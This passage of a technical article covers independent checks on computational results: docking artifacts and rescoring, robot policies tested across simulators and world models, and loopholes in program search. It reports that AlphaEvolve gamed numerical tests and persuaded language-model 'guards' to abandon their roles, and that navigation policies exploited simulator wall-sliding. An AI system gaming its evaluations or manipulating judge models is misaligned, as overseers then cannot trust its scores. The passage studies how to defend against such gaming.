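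One remedy is to choose molecules from a wider range of ranks. In a simulation with large libraries, taking 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million, reduced the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Mailhot and colleagues report that artifacts usually start to appear in the top 1 in 1,000,000 of a library, and they picked molecules from across the top 1 in 250,000.

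Once chemists know about an error, they can also change the search to avoid it. *Filtering and Hit Picking*, a guide to the DOCK program, describes a limit that excludes strained shapes before docking. Such changes only remove kinds of artifacts that someone has already noticed. A trial on a small library is unlikely to reveal artifacts, because they are rare and differ from one protein to another.

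Despite the artifacts, larger screens have found better inhibitors of AmpC. Mailhot and colleagues give hit rates of 2% for a library of 99 million molecules, 25% for 1.7 billion and 37% for 13.2 billion. The 37% figure presumably uses a stricter definition of a hit than the 106 of 241 in the table. They also compared 187 tested molecules from each of the two larger screens. The 13.2 billion library gave 27 inhibitors with a K below 13 micromolar (µM, millionths of a mole per litre), and the 1.7 billion library gave 11. This is good evidence for AmpC, which the group has studied for many years, but AmpC is only one protein. Hit rates from small tests are also imprecise, as medchemash notes in *virtual screening validated*. With 40 tested molecules, a hit rate of 25% has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

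### A second score on AmpC

A more general remedy is to rescore the top molecules with a method that has different errors. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on AmpC with FACTS, which calculates the effect of water more carefully than docking does. FACTS uses an *implicit solvent*, meaning that it treats water as a continuous medium instead of simulating individual water molecules, so it was fast enough to rescore up to 500,000 molecules per protein.

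Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a blog post on the study, describes the first test. A laboratory had already tested more than 1,400 molecules from the screen of 1.7 billion. When the researchers plotted the two scores against each other, most of the real inhibitors fell into one cluster. Of the 268 tested molecules outside it, 262 showed no activity even at 200 µM. About 2% of these outliers were active, compared with about a quarter of the molecules tested in the whole screen. In earlier screens of nine proteins, FACTS flagged 7 to 19% of the top molecules as outliers. The flagged molecules included no strong binders for six of the proteins and one for each of the other three.

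Those results were already known when the researchers applied the filter, so they next chose 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested and had them made.

| | Active at 200 µM | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by FACTS | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 38 | 89 |
| All | 51 | 77 | 128 |

Removing the flagged molecules raises the hit rate from 40% to 57% and would have avoided 39 syntheses without losing an inhibitor. FACTS could still reject some active molecules, however. If 7% of such flagged molecules were active, a sample of 39 would contain no active ones about one time in 17. The 2% from the first test is a more likely figure.

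The filter also passed 38 inactive molecules, so it caught only half of the failures. It was designed to find molecules on which the two methods disagree unusually strongly. If both methods overrate a molecule by a similar amount, it stays in the cluster and becomes a false pass.

The improvement from 40% to 57% depends on how many flagged molecules the researchers included. If a fraction *f* of the candidates is flagged and none of these is active, the hit rate without the filter is

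(1 − f) · 57%

In the forward test, *f*, the share of top molecules that were artifacts, was 30%. If it were 10%, the filter would raise the hit rate only from 52% to 57%. If the library were so large that *f* reached 90%, the filter would raise the hit rate from 6% to 57%. The filter therefore helps a team much more when it picks from the very top of a huge library.

### Free-energy calculation

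Wu and colleagues also tried two methods that need more computation. One was GBMV, another implicit-solvent model. According to Practical Fragments, it found at best 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 real inhibitors, so it did worse than the faster FACTS. The other, *absolute binding free-energy perturbation* (AB-FEP), found 37 artifacts and flagged no confirmed inhibitor.

AB-FEP simulates the movements of the molecule, the protein and individual water molecules. In one set of simulations, the software gradually switches off the interactions between the molecule and the surrounding water. In another, it does the same with the molecule in the protein's pocket. The difference gives the binding free energy:

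ΔG = ΔG_off(water) − ΔG_off(pocket)

If switching off the interactions takes 20 kcal/mol in water and 28 kcal/mol in the pocket, ΔG is −8 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a K of about 1.4 µM. The software also has to hold the molecule in place with artificial restraints while its interactions are switched off, and correct for the restraints' effect. Schrödinger (2023), which sells such software, calculates part of this correction analytically.

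An AB-FEP calculation commonly takes hours on a graphics processor. At ten hours per molecule, rescoring 500,000 molecules would take one processor 570 years, so AB-FEP is practical only for a small selection. But making a molecule takes weeks and often costs a hundred dollars or more, so a few hours of computing to avoid a useless synthesis can be worthwhile.

The comparison probably favours FACTS. If the counts of 24 and 37 refer to the 39 inactive molecules that FACTS had flagged, as seems likely, neither of the other methods could have beaten it. The counts then don't cover the 38 inactive molecules that FACTS let through, where a better method would be most useful. Schrödinger also took part in the study. In its own description of the workflow, it claims that AB-FEP consistently moved active molecules to the top and reduced false positives, but independent tests would be more convincing.

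Earlier work on AmpC suggests why another implicit-solvent model may add little. *An Efficient Implementation of the Nwat-MMGBSA Method to Rescore Docking Results* measured how often a scoring method ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen decoy. Docking did so about 72% of the time, and standard implicit-solvent rescoring barely improved on this. Adding 30 or 60 individual water molecules around the pose improved the rankings and made them more reproducible, with r² between repeated runs rising from 0.66 to 0.84 and 0.91, respectively. Implicit-solvent models treat water as a continuous medium, so they cannot represent the particular positions of water molecules that link a drug to a protein.

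### Rescoring on other proteins

In *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) applied eight rescoring methods to the tested molecules from ten successful screens. The methods ranged from simple empirical formulas and machine learning to molecular mechanics and quantum mechanics. The most sophisticated methods usually did best, but none of the eight reliably separated binders from inactive molecules in all ten screens.

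Wu and colleagues looked for a few molecules with grossly wrong scores, while Sindt and colleagues tried to tell good candidates from bad ones throughout each hit list. The second task is harder, partly because every molecule on such a list already has a good docking score, and the narrow range of scores lowers the correlations. The 38 false passes on AmpC fit this pattern. A team can reasonably use a second score to remove extreme outliers, but can't count on it to rank the rest correctly.

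Learned affinity predictors, which are neural networks trained on known complexes of proteins and molecules, are an attractive check because they are fast. Abo-Dahab, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Single-Pose Docking, Consensus Rescoring, and Supervised ML on the LIT-PCBA Library*, tested two, GNINA and NMDN, on 15 proteins and about 578,000 molecules that laboratories had found active or inactive. They measured the *enrichment factor*, which is the proportion of active molecules among the top-ranked 1% divided by the proportion in the whole set, so a random ranking would score about 1.

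| Method | Median enrichment factor |
|---|---|
| AutoDock (conventional docking) | 1.10 |
| DiffDock (neural-network docking) | 1.17 |
| GNINA on AutoDock's poses | 2.14 |
| GNINA on DiffDock's poses | 0.84 |
| Average of rankings from all methods | 1.9 |
| Model trained on results for the same proteins | 4.49 |

A factor of 2.14 means that if 1% of the molecules are active, the top 1,000 of 100,000 contain about 21 active ones instead of 10. Abo-Dahab and colleagues call this only slightly better than random screening. Averaging the rankings was more robust in some cases but did not beat the best single predictor. The last model did much better, but it was trained on three quarters of the tested molecules for each protein, and a team with a new protein has no such data.

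Learned predictors can also do well for the wrong reason. Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, note that many such models distinguish binders from non-binders by exploiting biases in the selection of molecules in the data, without using information about how those molecules interact with the protein. Abo-Dahab and colleagues cite a similar finding for DiffDock, whose success rate fell by about 40 percentage points on complexes unlike its training examples. Two predictors trained on the same public data may therefore agree because they learned the same bias.

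### What the stages have in common

The calculations in a screening pipeline are less independent than they seem from their names, because each one usually reuses inputs from the one before.

| | Docking | Implicit-solvent rescoring | AB-FEP | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | finds it | usually takes it from docking | usually starts from it | real |
| Protein | usually rigid | usually the same structure | moves, starting from the same structure | real |
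| Charge and tautomer | predicted | usually the same | usually the same | real |
| Water | crude estimate | continuous medium | individual molecules | real |

FACTS replaces the docking program's treatment of water, so it can catch molecules whose desolvation penalty was too low. It is less likely to catch a wrong tautomer if it receives that tautomer from the docking program. This would be a serious gap for the sigma-2 receptor, where nearly all of the top 100 molecules had wrong tautomers.

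Even an accurate AB-FEP calculation can mislead if it is run on the wrong form of a molecule. Suppose a molecule binds well only in a form that makes up 1% of it in water, but the prediction program identifies this form as the usual one. Since 99% of the molecules have to change form before binding, the real K is 100 times higher than the calculation for the rare form gives. All three calculations leave out the energy of this change, 2.7 kcal/mol, which is larger than the typical error of the docking functions above. Rerunning the calculation once for each of the other plausible forms can reveal the error.

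Abo-Dahab and colleagues' results show how much the pose matters. For one protein, the opioid receptor OPRK1, GNINA scored the same molecules with an enrichment factor of 12.5 using AutoDock's poses and zero using DiffDock's. Deep Origin's *where docking and virtual screening drop the ball in drug discovery*, a company blog post, warns that free-energy calculations inherit such errors. A simulation lets the molecule shift slightly, but it may be too short for the molecule to turn around in the pocket. A team can dock its best candidates with a second program and, if the poses differ, start the free-energy calculation from both. Relaxing a pose before scoring it does not reliably help. In Sindt and colleagues' comparison, it improved the physics-based methods only marginally and made the empirical and learned ones worse.

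Finally, docking and AB-FEP may use similar *force fields*, the formulas and constants that give the energy of an arrangement of atoms. If a chemical group has the wrong electric charge in both, both will overrate molecules with that group.

### Molecules designed for a high docking score

Some programs invent molecules instead of searching a list, which gives them more freedom to exploit the scoring function. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) compared four such programs. On its two hit-finding test tasks, 46% and 65% of the molecules from the best program, Saturn, counted as hits after only 3,000 docking runs per task. A hit in this benchmark is a molecule with a good docking score that also satisfies rules for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, so these percentages are not comparable with the 57% on AmpC, which was measured in a laboratory.

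To check whether the programs were exploiting the docking score, Simonyan and colleagues inspected generated molecules by eye and found no implausible structures. That rules out crude exploits, but a desolvation penalty that is too low isn't visible in a drawing of a molecule. They also ran PoseBusters on high-scoring poses. It can reject poses with physically impossible features, such as overlapping atoms or distorted bonds, but can't show that a plausible pose binds. Simonyan and colleagues suggest more advanced simulations to guard against exploits.

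They also found that the docking program could give the same molecule different scores in repeated runs. Three separate runs at a moderate search effort gave more stable results than one run at twice that effort.

Docking is a better check on molecules that were designed without docking scores. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends docking as an independent filter for molecules designed with other predictors, but not as a measurement of affinity.

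### False hits in the laboratory

An assay also has errors, because it measures binding indirectly. Mailhot and colleagues mixed AmpC with nitrocefin, an antibiotic that changes colour when the enzyme breaks it down, and measured for 55 seconds how fast the colour changed. An inhibitor slows the change. They tested each molecule at 40, 100 and 300 µM and estimated the concentration that halves the rate (IC₅₀). Because the inhibitor competes with nitrocefin for the enzyme, they converted this to

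K = IC₅₀ / (1 + S/K_m)

where S is the concentration of nitrocefin, here 50 µM, and K_m is a constant for how readily the enzyme processes it, here 180 µM. Their best new inhibitor had an IC₅₀ of 0.28 µM, which gives a K of 0.22 µM.

Anything else that slows the colour change looks like inhibition. The most common cause is *aggregation*, in which molecules clump together into particles that trap the enzyme. In an early screen of a large physical library against AmpC, 1,274 molecules appeared to be inhibitors. About 95% of them were sensitive to detergent, which breaks up such particles. Of the other 70, 25 were relatives of penicillin, 12 reacted indiscriminately with proteins, and 33 were aggregators or did not give repeatable results. The screen found no new inhibitors that bound specifically and reversibly.

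The researchers then used docking to choose 16 molecules from the same library and tested them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray measurements confirmed their predicted poses. Docking helped here because its errors had little to do with aggregation. The two methods may still share a bias, since many scoring functions favour greasy molecules, which also tend to aggregate.

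Mailhot and colleagues therefore added detergent to every assay. They also shone light through solutions of ten potent, relatively greasy inhibitors to look for particles and found none. Wu and colleagues tested their ten most potent inhibitors for aggregation, and one formed particles. If a tenth of all 51 of their hits did the same, about five would be false, and the hit rate among unflagged molecules would fall from 57% to 52%.

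Assay conditions can also differ from those in the calculation. Mailhot and colleagues predicted electric charges at a pH of 7.4, about that of blood, but ran the assay at 6.5. An acid that is half charged at pH 7 would be 72% charged at pH 7.4 and 24% charged at pH 6.5, so it could pass the charge filter and then look weaker in the assay than it would be in blood.

In drug development, even the laboratory assay is a simplified test, because it uses a purified enzyme instead of an infected patient. A useful AmpC inhibitor must also dissolve, reach the enzyme inside living bacteria and be safe for the patient, and neither docking nor the enzyme assay tests these properties.

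## Checks on robot policies and on programs written by AI

After training a policy in one simulator, many teams test it in a second *physics engine*, the software that computes motion and contact, before trying it on the robot. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a process in which developers first replay a humanoid's trained policy in MuJoCo. They then run it in a third simulator, Webots, with the same robot model and software interface that they use on the real machine, and finally try it on hardware. If the policy fails at any stage, they may change the training motions, the randomization ranges or the simulator settings and train again.

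This kind of test can also catch ordinary software mistakes. The tools that come with *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) run the same observation and control code in the second simulator and on the robot, so if the code swaps two joint angles, the simulated robot will probably fall before the code is run on the real one.

Teams don't always choose the second engine for its accuracy. *Too Much of a Good Thing* uses MuJoCo because it runs on many platforms, needs less computing and is easy to use, and then makes it accurate through extensive measurements of the robot. None of these reasons is about whether MuJoCo's errors differ from those of the training simulator.

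### Does passing the second engine predict success?

Hardly any published study measures this. Most report only how policies did in the second engine.

*UniLab* (2026) moved policies between two simulation engines in both directions and ran 100 episodes in each. The policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip completed every episode in both engines, and only those for a shuttle run did noticeably worse. The successes could mean that the policies were good or that the engines share errors, and only robot trials could show which. Even 100 successes in 100 episodes are compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

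*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) used a harder test. A humanoid trained in Isaac Lab had to recover in MuJoCo from five starting poses, under pushes of up to 500 newtons. Without pushes, it always succeeded. With pushes of 200 newtons, it recovered more than half the time from standing or squatting. From sitting or lying on its back, it recovered less than a quarter of the time once the push exceeded 100 newtons. The researchers observed that MuJoCo's stricter contact model is closer to real hardware, but did not report a correlation.

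*DeepInsight II* (2026) comes closest to an answer. The study used success in simulation to choose which motions a Unitree G1 humanoid would attempt, then ran 25 motions three times each with two versions of a controller, for 150 runs. The real robot followed the motions less accurately than the simulated one, and its accelerations were smaller. These gaps are useful for improving the simulator. But the robot attempted only motions that had passed in simulation, so the study can't show how much a pass improves the odds of success on the real robot.

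To learn whether a simulator check helps, a team needs to try some of the rejected policies on the robot too, perhaps with the robot hanging from a safety harness. Suppose 20 policies pass the check and 18 of them, or 90%, walk on the robot. If 90% of the rejected policies would also have walked, the check did not select better policies.

### The robots that slid along walls

An older study of wheeled robots did compare simulated and real results, and found an exploit in the process. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether scores like those in the 2019 AI Habitat Challenge carry over to a real robot. The challenge scored navigation policies in a simulator called Habitat, where the robot received camera images and the coordinates of a goal, and had to stop within 20 centimetres of it. For the comparison, the researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a room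 in three arrangements, scanned each one into Habitat, and ran nine policies along the same routes in the room and in the simulator. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

Across the nine policies, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. It was 0.60 for *SPL*, which scores a failed run as 0 and a successful run as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. In 9 of the 36 possible pairs of policies, the one with the better simulated SPL did worse on the robot.

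When Kadian and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through the wall. A policy could therefore graze corners and get credit for a route shorter than any the real robot could take.

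The averages below, calculated from the study's SPL scores, show which policies benefited.

| Policies | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

With sliding on, the simulator overrated the policies trained with sliding by 0.16 and the others by 0.08. With sliding off, it slightly underrated both groups. Three policies is a small sample, but this is what one would expect if they had learned in training to exploit the flaw.

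Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise. The best, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. They chose this setting using the same nine policies, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. With nine policies, the 95% confidence interval for 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Part of the rise also came from greater variation in the simulated results, because with sliding on, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, leaving little difference to correlate with real-world results.

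The simulated noise was based on measurements of this type of robot, but predictions were better without it, so here too adding detail did not increase fidelity.

The same policies might also have passed a check in a second simulator. According to Kadian and colleagues, sliding was also the default in two other navigation simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common elsewhere, because it makes control smoother for human users. Later work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), turned sliding off because of this study.

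### Learned world models as evaluators

Soft or unusual objects are hard to simulate in physics engines, and modelling each one takes time. Several groups now test policies in a *video world model* instead, which is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Given an image of the starting scene, the policy chooses an action, the network generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. At the end, a person or an AI model that can interpret video judges whether the robot succeeded.

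In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) compared this method with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. On five eight-second tasks, the world model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, toys or unfamiliar objects, and rebuilt those scenes on a real table. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, based on only a few conditions. The generated videos also showed dangerous behaviour, such as closing a laptop with scissors on it, which the team reproduced with props.

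Other groups report similar agreement. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their evaluator preserved the ranking of policies, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.78 for that evaluator. The table also lists *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *RoboScape* (2025) and *DreamTrue* (2026). The last two used a physics simulator instead of a real robot.

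| Study | What it compared | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | policies on tabletop tasks | real robot | 0.78 |
| Gemini Robotics Team | one policy in altered scenes | real robot | 0.86 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | six policies, 90 sessions each | real robot | 0.983 |
| *RoboScape* | one policy at different stages of training | simulator | 0.953 |
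| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty | simulator | 0.937 (rank) |

The highest figures come from easier tests. A half-trained policy and a finished one differ so much that even a rough evaluator can tell them apart. With six policies, the confidence interval for 0.983 extends down to 0.85. The world model in that study also received each policy's sequence of actions, apparently recorded in the real sessions. This is easier than predicting a trial that nobody has run, because the actions can reveal a failure, such as when a robot misses a cup and reaches for it again.

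A physics simulator can do about as well if someone reconstructs the scene carefully. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the lowest correlation between simulated and real success was 0.897.

Many of these studies also report the *mean maximum rank violation*, which counts a wrong ranking more heavily when the policies' real success rates are further apart. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the evaluator wrongly ranks above or below it, and then averages these differences. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time in real trials, and the evaluator predicts 70%, 40% and 45%. The evaluator reverses the last two, so the differences are 0, 10 and 10 points, and the average is 6.7 points, or 0.067. In the Gemini Robotics Team's study,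 the value for the altered scenes was 0.06.

### Imagined grasps and shared training data

A gate also needs the success rate itself, and here the errors often favour the policy. In DreamTrue's comparison, the other world models tended to show a completed task after the gripper had missed the object. Their predictions followed the line

predicted success = 0.919 · actual success + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would score about 9%, one that succeeded 10% of the time would score 18%, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would score 91%. The overstatement is largest for the worst policies, which are the ones that a check should stop. The researchers' own model stayed close to the true rates, with an average error of 7.1 percentage points instead of 12.9.

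Such errors are difficult to avoid because contact is the hardest part to predict. Quevedo and colleagues' model reproduced arm movements well but had trouble with objects. In a video from the Gemini Robotics Team, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that an evaluator should also preserve the policies' risks.

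A world model may be more likely to predict false successes if it shares training data with the policy it is checking. Robot policies often learn from recordings of experts, who seldom miss. A world model trained on the same recordings has many examples of a gripper closing and an object rising, but few of a gripper closing on nothing. If the policy closes the gripper a centimetre to the side of a cup, the recordings have not trained the policy to recover or the world model to predict a failure. Singh's simulators had the same gap, since their 200 seconds of walking data contained no falls.

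None of these studies isolates the effect of shared data. The Gemini Robotics Team's ordinary tests resembled the training data of both the policies and the world model, yet the predicted success rates were too low. False successes were therefore not the main error in those tests. A direct test would be to train one evaluator on the policy's training recordings and another on recordings from elsewhere that include many failures, then compare how much each overrates the policy.

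The judge can also share errors with the policy. *WorldEval* (2025) trained its world model on 1,400 real robot runs and used Gemini 2.0 to decide which videos showed success. The Gemini Robotics Team used human judges but plans to automate this step. When told to pick up a pink brush, one of the team's policies went for a more familiar banana. An automated judge built on a similar model might make the same mistake and count the banana as a success.

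The measured correlations also apply only to policies trained outside the evaluator. If a team trains a policy in the world model, the policy earns a reward for every imagined grasp, so the overstatement could become much larger than 9 points.

A team can use real trials to correct such errors. *Physical AI* describes a statistical method that combines simulated and real trials and needs 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials for the same precision. By the control-variate formula, that saving corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.45 to 0.5 between individual simulated and real episodes. An evaluator that ranks policies well may therefore still predict individual runs poorly.

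### Staged tests in AI program search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs. A user supplies a goal, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every candidate (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). A language model then repeatedly rewrites the better-scoring programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

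Scoring one program can take hours, so a short first test can save time by discarding bad candidates early. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives the settings for a two-stage test of this kind in OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve. The researchers used OpenEvolve to improve instructions for a language model. Each candidate first got two runs on a single example. If it scored above 0.01, it went on to the full test, with five runs on each of 15 examples. If half the candidates fail the first stage, the average number of runs per candidate drops from 75 to 39.5. The threshold is so low that it should remove almost no candidates except broken ones. Both stages use the same kind of score, so the second stage reduces noise but doesn't check the scoring method.

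Georgiev and colleagues' work on *Kakeya sets* had a more independent second stage. These sets of points contain a line in every direction, and the aim is to make them as small as possible. AlphaEvolve scored each construction by its average size over many prime numbers. For promising constructions, the mathematicians asked Deep Think, an AI reasoning system, for a formula and a proof, and compared the formula with the computed sizes. This worked in three dimensions, where another system, AlphaProof, translated one proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

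### Loopholes in numerical tests

The mathematicians needed this care because AlphaEvolve often found loopholes in their tests. Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes a search for a polygon in which each corner is equally distant from four others. The first test accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place.

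Two points side by side at a spacing of *s* differ by only about s²/2 in their distance from a point one unit away, or 0.0000005 when *s* is 0.001. The revised test divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so moving the points closer together no longer helps. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four.

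Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or *interval arithmetic*, which computes a range certain to contain the answer. Where uncertainty remains, the score should be based on the worst case. The mathematicians did this for the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A program could get an undeserved score by specifying positions that are all legal, even though the sofa would cut through a wall when moving between them. The revised test counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout, so it slightly underestimates the volume but can't reward an illegal sofa. For a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve's best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 by this test and an estimated true volume of 1.84. The better of the two earlier designs has an estimated volume of 1.77.

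Exact arithmetic can also exclude good solutions. Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates so that they could count exactly how many points lie on a set of lines, but some arrangements can't be drawn with such points.

Tests that relied on language models were even easier to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for three guards in a logic puzzle, each played by an inexpensive language model. It soon found a correct strategy that should always win $110, but the average was only $83 because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began writing questions that persuaded the guards to abandon their roles, which broke the rules but earned the full $110.

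A proof removes numerical loopholes, but someone still has to state the right problem. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician designs scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interprets the resulting constructions as conjectures or proof sketches, and supplies the proofs.

### Keeping one check out of the search

Adding a second imperfect test doesn't solve the problem if its scores also go back to the search. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits the first test, one in 1,000 exploits the second, and the two loopholes are unrelated. Then about one in a million exploits both. A search through ten million candidates would generate about ten of these, and if both scores count, they could rank highest. If the team withholds the second score, the search does not select for the second loophole, so a winner that exploits the first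 test has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of also exploiting the second. If the two tests share a loophole, withholding one does not help.

A held-back test can reveal failures that the scores used in a search miss, as one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems shows. The task was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. The researchers told AlphaEvolve that its program had to work for grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all perfect squares, but when the researchers ran one such program on all sizes, its results on the others were inconsistent. Scoring more perfect squares during the search could not have revealed this.

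Held-back tests can also show when further search adds little. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scored programs from several stages of searches by OpenEvolve and similar systems on a benchmark that the searches had not used. OpenEvolve's program reached 0.850 after about 10 evaluations and peaked at only 0.862 after about 1,000.

*FeatureArc* (2026) has a coding agent add to the same program in several stages and checks each stage with hidden tests. The agent can run its own tests but never learns whether it passed the hidden ones, and after a failure it continues from its faulty code. This makes it hard to write code for the tests instead of the task. A team building real software would want to fix the fault, and would then need new hidden tests. A different author should write these tests from the requirements, since separately written programs can share mistakes.

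A pass or fail result alone also reveals information about the test, which the search can use if it continues. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that an independent evaluator, including a held-out test, decide in each round which changes an agent may keep. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 such changes passes is 92%. The team should therefore reserve another test for the final version and use it only once.

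Robot teams can do the same with the simulators they already have. Booster Lab's procedure lets failures in both MuJoCo and Webots guide retraining. A team could instead use only MuJoCo failures to guide retraining and run Webots once, on the finished policy.

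## From a passed check to the first real trials

A policy that passes a check in a simulator not used for its training is probably not exploiting a quirk unique to the training simulator. It may still depend on something that both simulators get wrong. The first real trials should therefore test the assumptions the two simulators share, in conditions where a failure does little damage.

### Listing and ranking the common assumptions

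A team can draw up a list of common assumptions by comparing the two simulators' equations, input data, idealized conditions and scoring rules. Someone who built neither simulator should add to it, because builders easily overlook what they have always left out. For a walking robot, the list might look like this, with the most harmful assumption at the top:

| Both simulators assume | Harm if false | First test |
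|---|---|---|
| The battery holds 48 volts under load | The robot falls at full speed near people | Hang the robot from a harness, move its legs at full speed and record the voltage |
| The floor is hard | It stumbles on carpet | Walk slowly on carpet, in the harness |
| Sensor readings arrive within 10 milliseconds | It sways and wears out its joints | Compare time stamps while the robot stands |
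| The legs weigh what the drawings say | It uses more power | Weigh a leg |

The ranking shows which assumptions the team has to settle before it removes the harness. The team can still run quick tests first, such as weighing a leg, which takes only a few minutes. Before each test, the team writes down which results would contradict the assumption. For example, if the voltage drops to 42 volts, the motors lose about an eighth of their top speed, and the robot may not swing a leg forward in time to prevent a fall.

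A robot that walks perfectly across a concrete laboratory floor twenty times may still fail on carpet. If there are too many conditions to test, the team can use a statistical model to choose among them. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares six ways of doing this for camera angles, table heights and object positions, with a budget of 100 real trials.

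### Raising speed and risk in steps

Starting below full speed limits the damage, but an error that grows with speed may be too small to notice at first. The team should therefore compare measurements with predictions at each speed, even if the robot walks well. Suppose the knee motors need 2% more torque than predicted at 0.5 metres per second, 6% more at 1.0 and 14% more at 1.5. The excess grew by 4 points and then by 8, so if the increase doubles again, the excess could reach 30% at 2.0 metres per second. If the motors have only 20% in reserve, the team should stop at 1.5 and look for the cause, even though no trial has failed yet.

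NASA is using steps of this kind to test the X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud sonic boom. On its first flight, in October 2025, it reached 200 knots and 12,000 feet with its landing gear down, according to Aviation Week's *NASA's X-59 Returns To Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning*. Experimental aircraft usually start with the gear down and retract it only after meeting performance benchmarks (NASA, 2026). Keeping the gear down removes the risk that it will fail to extend before the first landing. The X-59 first flew with its gear up on 3 April 2026.

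In the first block of flights, the X-59 went up to 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95, just below the speed of sound. NASA (2026) reports that the team reviewed the results in late May before moving on to supersonic flight, which the aircraft had achieved by 10 June. The plan was then to fly at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, the conditions the aircraft was designed for, and later at Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet.

The team tested riskier conditions early in the first block, before some easier ones. In Newswav's *NASA's X-59 Advances Flight Testing Across All Speeds And Altitudes*, project manager Cathy Bahm says that the team flew high and fast to investigate these conditions, then lower and slower while working through the findings. That gave the engineers time to deal with problems before the next block.

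Strain gauges throughout the X-59 recorded the forces on its structure, so engineers could see how well it withstood them even on flights where nothing went wrong. The first supersonic flights were not meant to show whether the X-59 is quiet, because the aircraft flying alongside made a loud boom of its own. It is sensible to check the structure before the noise, since a structural failure could kill the pilot, which is far worse than a disappointing noise result.

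### Stopping rules

The team should set limits before the trials begin, because people may later want to continue for one more run. For the robot, it might stop a trial if the body tilts by more than 15 degrees or the voltage falls below 44 volts. Such limits will sometimes stop a trial unnecessarily. The X-59's second flight was supposed to last an hour, but the pilot landed after nine minutes because of a warning light. Engineers traced the warning to wrongly installed instrumentation, and the aircraft flew again six days later. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Second Flight Ends Early After In-Flight Warning* reports that NASA officials considered the decision to land correct. If pilots could ignore warnings that were probably false, they would also ignore some real ones.

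A team may stop trials for safety at any time, but stopping because the results look good biases the results. Suppose a policy that succeeds 60% of the time must succeed in at least 80% of its trials to pass. It has a 5% chance of passing in a fixed series of 20 trials. If the team checks the success rate after every trial from the fifth onwards and stops as soon as it reaches 80%, the chance rises to 38%. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that adaptive stopping raises the false positive rate unless the analysis corrects for it.

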